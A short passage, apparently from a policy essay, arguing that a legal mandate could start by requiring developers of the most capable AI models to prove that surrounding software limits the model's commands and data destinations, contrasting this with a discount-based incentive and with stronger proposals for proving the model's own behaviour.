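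A mandate can also start small. The law could require developers of the most capable models to prove that the software around a model restricts which commands it can run and where it can send data. Regulators could require proof of more properties over time, as Wood proposed for household devices. This requirement would be meaningful without being a ban. It would fall far short of what Tegmark and Omohundro want, because the model's own behavior would remain unproved, but unlike a discount, it would bind a developer that has no financial reason to care about a trillion-dollar disaster.
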